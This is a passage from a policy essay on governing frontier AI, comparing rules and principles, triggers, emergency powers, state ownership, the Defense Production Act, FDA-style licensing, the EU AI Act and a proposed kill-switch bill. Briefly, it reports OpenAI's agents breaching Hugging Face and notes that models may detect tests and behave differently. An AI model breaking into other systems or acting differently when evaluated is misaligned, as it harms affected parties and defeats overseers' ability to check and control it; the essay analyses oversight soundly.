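Legislators can save time by writing less detail into the law. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. The rule is easier to enforce and makes it clearer to companies what they must do, but it can go out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. The principle adapts better, but companies must guess what the regulator will accept, and the regulator must spend more on enforcement. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, overseeing developers closely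 and urgently building up the regulator, then moving towards rules as safety practices mature.

This advice rests on seven stated assumptions, two of which seem to conflict. One is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and the other is that they are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. Both can be true, because criticising a safety plan is easier than inventing one, but a regulator can't criticise evidence it hasn't seen. Without good access, the developer decides what a principle means, and the advice also assumes that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest.

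A trigger fixed in advance saves time once something has happened. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to a set level, so nobody has to debate it during a crash. AI has no equivalent of a share price, which makes it harder to tell when a trigger has been reached. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research is an example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date, or nearly one doubling at the four-month rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to her comment in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

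A trigger settles what to do, but people can still argue about whether it has been met. A law that uses one should specify who takes the measurement and what the developer may do while the result is in dispute.

A governance model should also specify what happens if the overseer runs out of time. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before public release, within a deadline set by statute. If the center missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The center could recommend changes but not block a release. This would give companies more certainty about when they could release a model, which is presumably part of the appeal to OpenAI. But a legislature could weaken oversight without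 voting to do so, by underfunding the center. If release had to wait for the evaluation instead, an agency could keep a model off the market by failing to evaluate it.

Delegated rule-making lets an agency or minister change the details of a law, such as a computing threshold or a list of required tests, without a new statute. This could cut the delay from years to months. But unelected officials would write much of the law's substance, and a threshold might change after a developer has planned a training run but before the run ends. A legislature can limit the loss of accountability by listing what the agency or minister may change and keeping the right to reject changes.

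Expiry dates force a decision but don't speed it up. A rule that lapses after two years lasts for about six doublings at the four-month rate, or fewer than four at the long-run rate. Renewal keeps the rule current, but it also gives companies a regular chance to lobby, and a deadlocked legislature may let a useful protection lapse. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also put expiry dates on AI agents, so that each one stops unless its owner renews it. Expiry dates seem better suited to permissions like these than to protections, because a permission that lapses by accident stops work for a while, whereas nobody may notice that a safety law has lapsed until something goes wrong.

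Emergency orders are the fastest tool, but officials are hardest to hold to account when they use them, because they act first and explain later. Companies also can't plan for these orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let their proposed supervisor order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. OpenAI's agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face on 11 July. Three days was too short to adopt a new principle or delegated rule, but someone with emergency powers could have issued an order in that time if they had known what was happening.

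### If growth is slower than it looks

The writer Naam presents respectable evidence on the other side in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI does in real research. He finds that from June to October, the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's figures support him at least on how capable agents are. If agents succeed at 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on real work is probably no more than a few hours, well below the 16 hours at which METR's test became unreliable. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released enough detail.

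Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. METR's estimate for Anthropic also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analysis choices, and is 1.4 times when METR includes all developers' models. Infobae reports METR's caution that earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

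Faster research also does not prove that AI will keep accelerating its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question into three steps: better models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research even if computing power stays fixed, and the research has to produce better models. The strength of the first step surprised him. On the second, he thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power already cancels the gains, but says a shortage could still limit progress later. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

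The choice between yearly and quarterly inspections of a company like Anthropic depends heavily on the size of the speed-up, which nobody knows well. If development is 1.1 times as fast as before, a year brings about 13 months of progress at the old pace, and yearly inspections work roughly as well as they used to. At 1.9 times, a year brings about 23 months of progress, and at 3 times it brings three years.

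The case against relying on new legislation for each problem depends much less on the growth rate. Even if task length doubled only once a year, it would have doubled more than five times in the time the AI Act took. The case for emergency powers hardly depends on growth rates, since if agents can break into another company in three days, a response is needed within three days whether the next model is twice as good or only slightly better.

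Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to tie most reviews to events, such as the start of a large training run or a jump in internal test scores, with a fixed date as a backstop. If the sceptics are right, these events will happen less often and the extra reviews will add little work. But the overseer has to hear about the events. Zvi points out that anyone who counts only public models can still argue that progress has been steady apart from one jump, and that Anthropic's unreleased models break the pattern.

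## Having the state plan or own frontier development

A government that struggles to monitor private developers or keep up with them could direct frontier development itself. If it owned the developer, it could read the logs without a subpoena and slow a training run on its own authority. Governments have planned industries with very different degrees of control, from publishing forecasts to running the factories.

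| Form | What the state decides | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Indicative planning (France's postwar Plan) | National goals and forecasts, often backed by cheap credit | Its assets, its methods and the choice to ignore the plan |
| Procurement | What it will buy, and on what terms | Its other customers and the right to refuse |
| Compulsory orders (US Defense Production Act) | Which orders come first, and what information the company hands over | Ownership, profits and most of its methods |
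| Government-owned, contractor-run plants (US Atomic Energy Commission) | What to make, how much and under what security | Its staff, its know-how and a fee |
| Full ownership | Everything, including who runs the place | Nothing, though the former owners get compensation |

### Plans and purchases

Jean Monnet set up France's planning office in 1946. Its small staff brought officials, employers and trade unions together to agree targets for coal, steel, electricity and other basic industries. The planners hoped that a steelmaker would invest with more confidence if it knew how much steel its customers expected to buy. The planning was called "indicative" because the targets were not legally binding, but the state could still put pressure on companies. It owned the mines, the electricity supply and the largest banks, and could steer credit towards companies that cooperated. Economists disagree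 about how much the plans added to growth, and West Germany grew faster in the 1950s without anything like them.

An indicative plan for AI might forecast how much electricity and how many chips developers will need by 2030. This would help grid companies, which have to build years ahead of demand. It would have little effect on the pace of development, since frontier developers hardly need encouragement to invest.

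China has the most ambitious current plans. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, and the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of 70% uptake for new AI devices and agents by 2027. The state backs these goals with investment funds and subsidised computing, but largely lets developers choose what to train. The results have been mixed. DeepSeek, which startled its American rivals in January 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund and had not been chosen by state planners as the national champion. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a later model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and the training runs failed. This is a single report based on unnamed sources, but one would expect such delays when the state's goals for domestic chips conflict with its goals for AI models.

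The United States has relied more on buying. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to link its national laboratories' computers and data into a platform for AI-assisted science. The department picks the scientific problems, and participating AI companies keep their models and other business.

Defence contracts have produced much harsher pressure. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The legal site Lawfare reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Where an ordinary customer would have gone elsewhere, the Pentagon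 labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also stops defence contractors from using its Claude models in their Pentagon work.

The courts have split on this. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, which was based on a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the matter depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a supplier that builds its own restrictions into the product. Other federal agencies may still buy from Anthropic.

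Procurement looks like a weak way to plan frontier development. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, and the Pentagon contract equals about 0.04% of that. A customer of this size can shape the version it buys, but not what the company trains next. More state control also does not necessarily mean more caution, since in this case the state was trying to remove a developer's restrictions.

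### Compulsory orders

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is the main American law for directing private industry. Congress passed it during the Korean War. LawAI, a legal research institute, surveyed the existing powers that the US government could use over frontier AI and put the DPA at the top of its list. Three parts of the act survive:

- Title I lets the president make companies put certain contracts ahead of all others, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could claim cloud computing in a crisis. In theory it could also reserve chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or order the rest to put other work ahead of frontier models.
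- Title III pays for production through grants, loans and purchase commitments. The government could attach security or reporting conditions to the money.
- Title VII lets the government demand information by regulation or subpoena. It also protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, and helps agencies hire outside experts at higher pay.

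The act does not give the government the power to seize companies. The original version allowed it to requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the information power to make developers report on training, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. The government introduced the requirement the following January (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. LawAI considered the main legal objections to the requirement dubious, but thought it unusual to demand continuing reports in peacetime, since earlier surveys had each collected information from an industry only once.

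Using Title I of the Defense Production Act would be a much bigger step. Officials used its priority orders during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies, but nobody has used its allocation power since the Cold War. LawAI therefore thought it unlikely that a president would turn the act into a licensing system for AI, although the wording might allow it.

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the act allows this depends on exactly what the government demands. An order to serve the military ahead of other customers is close to the act's normal use. An order to retrain Claude without its restrictions would require a product that Anthropic does not make. No court has had to decide,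 because within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated the product as too dangerous for the military to use and the other treated it as essential to the military.

Critics with different politics worry about how broadly the act is now used. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, says that presidents of both parties use the act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider idea of national defence. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not meant the act as a tool to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

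The act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent system. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave its next expiry date as 30 September 2026. The text of a stopgap law that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in August included a further extension. Officials who plan to rely on the act should probably check that it is in force at the time.

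Export controls also let the Commerce Department decide which foreign buyers get advanced chips, but they generally do not cover software that a company has already published. The antitrust protection in Title VII could shelter an agreement among developers to limit the growth of their training runs, if the developers volunteered and the president approved. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace, but Trump has rejected the idea.

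### Government plants and soft nationalisation

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The AEC owned the laboratories, the production plants and, by law, the country's fissile material. It decided how much plutonium to make. Contractors ran the sites: General Electric at Hanford, Union Carbide at Oak Ridge and the University of California at Los Alamos. They hired and managed the workers, and usually received their costs plus a fee.

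Under the same arrangement, the government would own a frontier developer's data centres and model weights, set the size and timing of training runs, and decide who could use the results. The company, as contractor, would supply researchers and run the work, and would need permission to sell a public chatbot. The government could search every log but would still need the company's experts to explain what the logs meant, so it would face a milder version of the principal–agent problem.

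Most current proposals stop short of state planning or ownership. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expect the US government to gain control of AI laboratories gradually through security rules, contracts, oversight and perhaps shareholdings, without buying them outright. "Soft nationalization" can mean almost anything from background checks to a government veto over training, so a minister who hears the term should ask which decisions would move to the state.

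Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public–private partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. The partners would agree on a pilot project, increase investment if it went well, and later bring in the remaining frontier projects. Training would move to a few heavily protected sites, and companies would join partly because they would need to do so to get the chips. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than a project led by big technology companies or by one state. The plan depends on frontier training remaining so expensive that few can afford it, and he admits that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case.

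A government could instead own only an input to AI development, such as computing power. Kim recalls in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that Henry Ford bid in 1921 for the federal dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. Congress turned him down, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. A public computing company could similarly rent capacity to developers who accept certain conditions, but these would only matter to developers who could not get enough computing elsewhere.

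Trump has talked about the government taking shares in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate stock, and CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* gives the reported size as 5%. The model is the 2025 Intel deal, in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat. Such a stake is hardly state planning, since the public gets some of the profits but the managers still decide what to train. It also gives the government a financial reason to want the company to grow. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, 5% would be worth $70 billion, and a safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury $7 billion. A "golden share", which Kim also mentions, may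 by contrast pay nothing but lets the government veto particular decisions.

Opinion on these ideas does not follow party lines. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues from the left that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for embracing state shareholdings. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the calls for control as the latest of many similar demands made about earlier communications technologies.

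### What the planner would have to know

All the tighter forms of planning assume that the state knows enough to give good orders. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the classic reason to doubt this. Much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which supplier can deliver this week, and nobody can gather all of it in one office. Prices make this unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without needing to know why. A planner who abolishes the price has to find out how much tin each user could do without.

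Much frontier research depends on what engineers learn from failures they never publish, including which ideas are worth a large training run. What they learned last year may be of little use now. If officials had to approve each run, they would mostly defer to the engineers' judgement, and the runs would start later.

James C. Scott, an American political scientist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that planners tend to simplify the world until they can count it. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first crop was excellent, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth, insects and soil life that the trees needed but timber accounts did not record. A state planner overseeing AI development could easily count chips and training runs, and might run the whole programme by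 those numbers while the important advances came from better algorithms or from how companies used models internally. Scott wrote that large corporations simplify in the same way, so his argument does not support private control in every case.

The usual reply is to cite wartime planning, which is a strong but limited argument. From 1943 the American government allocated steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian programmes and largely left factories to work out how to use their share, so it did not need to know how to build an aircraft. AI has similar bottlenecks. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

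The Manhattan Project goes further, because the government directed research whose outcome nobody knew. Its leaders dealt with this uncertainty by funding several methods of producing bomb material at once, and they brought in industrial companies that knew how to build plants. But they had one customer, one product and an unmistakable test of success. A single project with a clear goal does not refute Hayek's argument, which was about coordinating an economy. A frontier model has millions of users with different purposes, and no test shows that it is safe enough as clearly as a test explosion showed that the bomb worked.

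How well planning would work therefore depends largely on what the state plans. It could probably cap the total computing used in a training run, or require every run above some size to take place at a protected site. It would do much worse at choosing research directions. A state-owned developer could leave those choices to its scientists, but the state would still lack the knowledge to direct the company.

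### What the planner would have to spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. That is nearly $2 billion a day, or about $83 million an hour. Rounded public figures from 2024 and 2025 look small beside it:

| Public spending | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
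|---|---|---|
| US government AI testing body, set aside by Congress in 2024 | Up to $10 million | 7 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, one year | £66 million | About an hour |
| First awards under the Genesis Mission | $320 million | 4 hours |
| US civilian AI research, one year | About $3 billion | A day and a half |
| EU fund for very large AI computing sites, several years | €20 billion | 12 days |
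| Manhattan Project, whole cost in today's money | About $35 billion | 18 days |

The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' advantage, because their figure includes ordinary cloud services and Amazon's warehouses, and an overseer does not need to spend as much as the companies it oversees. The British institute's budget may be quite respectable for testing other people's models, but it would be far too small for building a rival frontier model.

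The gap in staff and computing is similar. The British institute had a little over 100 technical staff in 2025, while the largest developers employ thousands of people. Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 advanced chips. Belfield estimated that the largest possible training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which is roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

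A state could buy a developer instead of building one. OpenAI's target valuation of $1.4 trillion and the nearly $2 trillion reported for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing add up to nearly $3.4 trillion, about half of what the US federal government spends in a year. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. A buyer of Anthropic would also inherit its computing commitments, of which about 80%, or over $410 billion, reportedly cannot be cancelled, so a government that nationalised the company to slow it down would still have to pay for the data centres.

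The United States can borrow on a scale that makes these sums possible, and taxpayers would get a valuable business in return. But much of that value lies in the researchers, who can resign, and a government cannot force them to write good code. The DPA lets agencies exceed normal civil-service pay for some experts, but that pay would still fall far short of what a frontier developer offers in shares. Smaller states could not realistically buy the leading developers, most of which are based in other countries anyway.

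### Control of pace and security, and who gets it

If a government could find the money and people, the best argument for a single state project would be that it has no domestic rival to race. Managers could wait for a safety review without losing customers to another laboratory. They would also have less reason to hide incidents from investors.

History suggests that owning frontier development would let a government slow it down but wouldn't make the government want to. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany surrendered. Trump rejects a slower pace on the grounds that the United States must beat China, so a federal project under him would presumably go faster. A single project might also alarm China more than several companies do, although Chinese planners may not see much difference.

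The security argument is stronger. Belfield cites RAND's five-level security scale, on which no AI company in 2024 had reached level three, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Keeping out a hostile state's spies takes help from intelligence agencies. But governments can provide that help without owning the developers, and state ownership doesn't guarantee security. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, then perhaps the most closely guarded laboratory in the world. Combining development into one project would also put everything worth stealing in one place.

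These gains come with the danger of giving one government, and in practice a few people in it, sole command of the most capable systems. At present a president who wants a model for surveillance has to find a company willing to supply it. Anthropic's refusal shows that this is a real obstacle, though refusing was expensive for the company. State-employed managers could refuse too, but the president could replace them. A president can also put considerable pressure on a company the state doesn't own. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), when Nvidia's chief executive resigned that month, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did so within days.

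State ownership should at least shorten the chain of delegation, since voters can blame a minister for a public project. But secrecy can undo this advantage. Harry Truman had chaired a Senate committee on wartime spending and served as vice president, yet he received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb only after becoming president.

The AEC's later history shows what happens when the state also inspects its own work. The commission ran the weapons programme and assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in no danger from the fallout, but in 1990 Congress set up a scheme to compensate those who had developed cancer. From 1954 the commission also both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics of this double role persuaded Congress to abolish the AEC in 1974 and give civilian reactors a separate regulator. The weapons plants stayed largely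 under their owner's supervision. Congress created an independent safety board for them in 1988, but gave it power only to make recommendations.

A state AI project would be prone to the same fault, and a government under pressure to beat a foreign rival would have a strong incentive not to correct it. Legislators who want such a project should set up an outside inspector before the first training run, because adding one will be much harder once the government has a lead to protect. The inspector should have its own budget, access to classified work and the legal power to stop a run.

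## Licensing developers and approving models through an agency

A government that does not want to own a frontier developer can still forbid it to act without permission. The agency that grants permission is an administrative hierarchy whose rules bind a private company instead of a public service. Governments control medicines, airliner designs and nuclear reactors this way, and people who want the same for AI often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its system for new drugs has seven steps:

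1. The legislature passes a statute. In 1938, after a liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress banned the sale of new drugs until the maker had sent the FDA evidence of safety. In 1962 it also demanded evidence that they worked.
2. The agency writes rules that turn the statute into detailed requirements for trials, factories and labels.
3. The company applies, in fact twice. It asks to test the drug on people and waits 30 days in case the FDA objects. After the trials, which usually take years, it asks to sell the drug.
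4. The agency decides. FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians go through the company's data, and aim to finish most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application.
5. Officials inspect factories and trial sites, and the company reports side effects once the drug is on sale.
6. If something goes wrong, the FDA can halt a trial, withdraw its approval or ask a court to seize the goods.
7. The company can appeal to more senior officials and then to the courts.

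Because the ban comes first, the company has to produce the evidence and the officials only have to judge it. This eases the principal–agent problem, though a company can still choose what to emphasise. It also matters what happens if the officials do not decide in time. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and Congress then required explicit approval. OpenAI's proposal to let developers release a model if government testers miss their deadline resembles the 1938 rule, except that the FDA had the power to refuse an application.

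### Why drug approval fits frontier AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain minimum experiments and its licence depends at least partly on the results. They concluded that simply copying the FDA model would work badly for frontier AI because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many parties share the work of building and running a system. They left the idea open because better tests and experience with other AI rules might remove some of these obstacles.

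Approval works when officials can define the product, experts agree on how to test it, and the serious risk begins at a clear moment of release. All three conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI.

A drug should stay the same after the FDA approves it, but a developer can change an AI model at any time with more training, new tools or more computing time per answer. OpenAI's tests showed that the same model can also behave very differently in another set-up, so approval for one set-up may mean little for the next. An agency that required a new application for every change would soon have a backlog it couldn't clear, but if it let the developer decide which changes matter, it would give up much of its authority.

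Drug trials also support a kind of calculation that model tests do not. If none of *n* volunteers suffers a certain side effect, the true rate among similar patients is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / *n*

With 3,000 volunteers, that is 1 in 1,000. An agency could give a model 3,000 tasks, but they would not be a random sample of what people will ask it to do next year, and the model might detect the test and behave differently. The licence would then depend largely on the officials' opinion of how hard the testers had tried.

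The worst problem is probably that models used internally have no moment of release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to three assumptions that AI laws inherited from product regulation: development ends before use begins, outside users create the risk, and duties start when the product reaches the market. Developers often run models internally with fewer safeguards than customers get. These models may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, and they help build their successors. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal model of this kind.

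Drug law partly addresses this by requiring a company to get permission before the first human trial as well as before the first sale. An AI agency could similarly license the start of a large training run or the first internal use of a model. But it would have to decide before anyone knew much about the finished model, so it would mostly judge the developer's precautions. It would also have to work faster than the FDA, since a ten-month review would last about two and a half doublings at the four-month rate.

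Approval probably works quite well for models whose weights are published for anyone to download. The file is fixed, the release happens at a clear point in time, and no regulator can get the copies back afterwards. Delaying release to test the model first seems justified, though the tests would be imperfect and users could retrain the model later.

### A use, a model or a company

A legislature that wants a licensing system must decide what to license. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare three options in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and prefer the company.

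Licensing particular uses would let officials treat a system that screens job applicants more strictly than one that writes poems. But if training has made a model prone to deceiving people, its users can rarely detect this or do anything about it. Use-based rules can also become worryingly broad. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill discussed by Ball and Ramakrishnan, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

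An agency that licenses models needs a way to identify the dangerous ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied on the amount of computing used in training. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations and later added a minimum cost of $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which improved by spending longer on each answer. The small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) gives further examples of efficient designs, including "mixture of experts" models, which send each input through only part of the network.

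Training compute is hard to count because legislators have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the compute another model used to generate training data. Instead of using a compute threshold, a law could apply to any model that shows dangerous behaviour, but developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest, as an illustration, a law for any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research last year or plans to do so this year. The law could cover how the company guards research secrets, vets staff and uses models internally, even though none of these involves a product on sale. It would also avoid disputes over whether an update counts as a new model. The company would regularly disclose the capabilities and bad tendencies it had found, and would report major decisions between disclosures. This approach resembles bank regulation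 more than drug approval, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a fairly easy answer to the objection that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Banking and company law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch. A harder objection is that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, a spending threshold will miss the companies that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They also leave open what a covered company should have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

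The case for licensing companies seems convincing for the few at the frontier, particularly on security and internal deployment. Spending and computing operations are both rough measures of danger, but officials can check accounts more easily than they can count operations. A company licence doesn't rule out approval of particular releases, and a government could reasonably require both when a release can't be reversed.

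### The European Union's regime

The EU's AI Act relies on a hierarchy but does not require a licence. A developer can release a general-purpose model without prior approval, but it must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

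The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. National authorities deal with most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). On 2 August 2026, the office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

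The office can ask for deeper access than METR had at OpenAI. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can ask for a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it, along with any access the developer's own staff have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the test. The office can also appoint outside experts, after checking their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

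The detailed standards come from a code of practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with developers and other groups, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, though developers must obey the Act either way, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The negotiated code has therefore become the usual way to comply with the Act. The Commission gained expertise it could not easily have hired, but the developers helped shape the standard that officials now apply to them.

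The office soon used its powers to request information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says the office expected developers to have signed the code or complied with its chapters some other way. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on the 26th. Mondaq describes two sets. In one, the office asked about security, independent evaluation and monitoring. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data to explain why. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies. A request does not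 mean that a company has broken the law, and these first requests are better evidence that the office will ask for information than that it can judge the answers.

A company that ignores a request or gives misleading information risks a fine, as does one that refuses access or breaks the underlying rules. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum for a company with worldwide annual turnover *T* at the higher of

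0.03 × *T* and €15 million

For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, or about 11 days' sales. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. On the earlier calculation of deterrence, if the office catches one violation in ten, the maximum fine would deter the €20 billion company only from violations that save it less than €60 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

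The Commission has stronger tools than fines. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Before it can fine anyone, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. But in an urgent case it can order interim measures based on initial evidence, in particular to keep a model off the market. This power is close to a veto on release, but the Commission must first notice the danger and act.

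Keeping a model off the market does little to control a model that its developer doesn't plan to sell. Whether the Act covers internal deployment is partly untested. Kwon and Casper think that running a system for the company's "own use" can bring it under the Act, and that the exemption for scientific research is narrow. The code also requires incident reports throughout a model's life. But the developer has to send its detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market, and decides for itself whether a later change is "material" enough to need a new assessment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, insists that the rules cover models' whole life cycle. The replies to the August requests may show whether developers agree.

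### The AI Kill Switch Act

American proposals for control by an agency are not yet law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the bill was not written in response, since the draft dates from 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed anything publicly.

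The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Once the secretary determined that such an incident had occurred, the department could order anything from the suspension of an account to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would check that it had complied.

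The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during that review. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Breaking the law could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and ten times as much if it disobeyed a shutdown order. This procedure reverses the FDA's, because the company needs no permission in advance but may have to stop before anyone has heard its objections.

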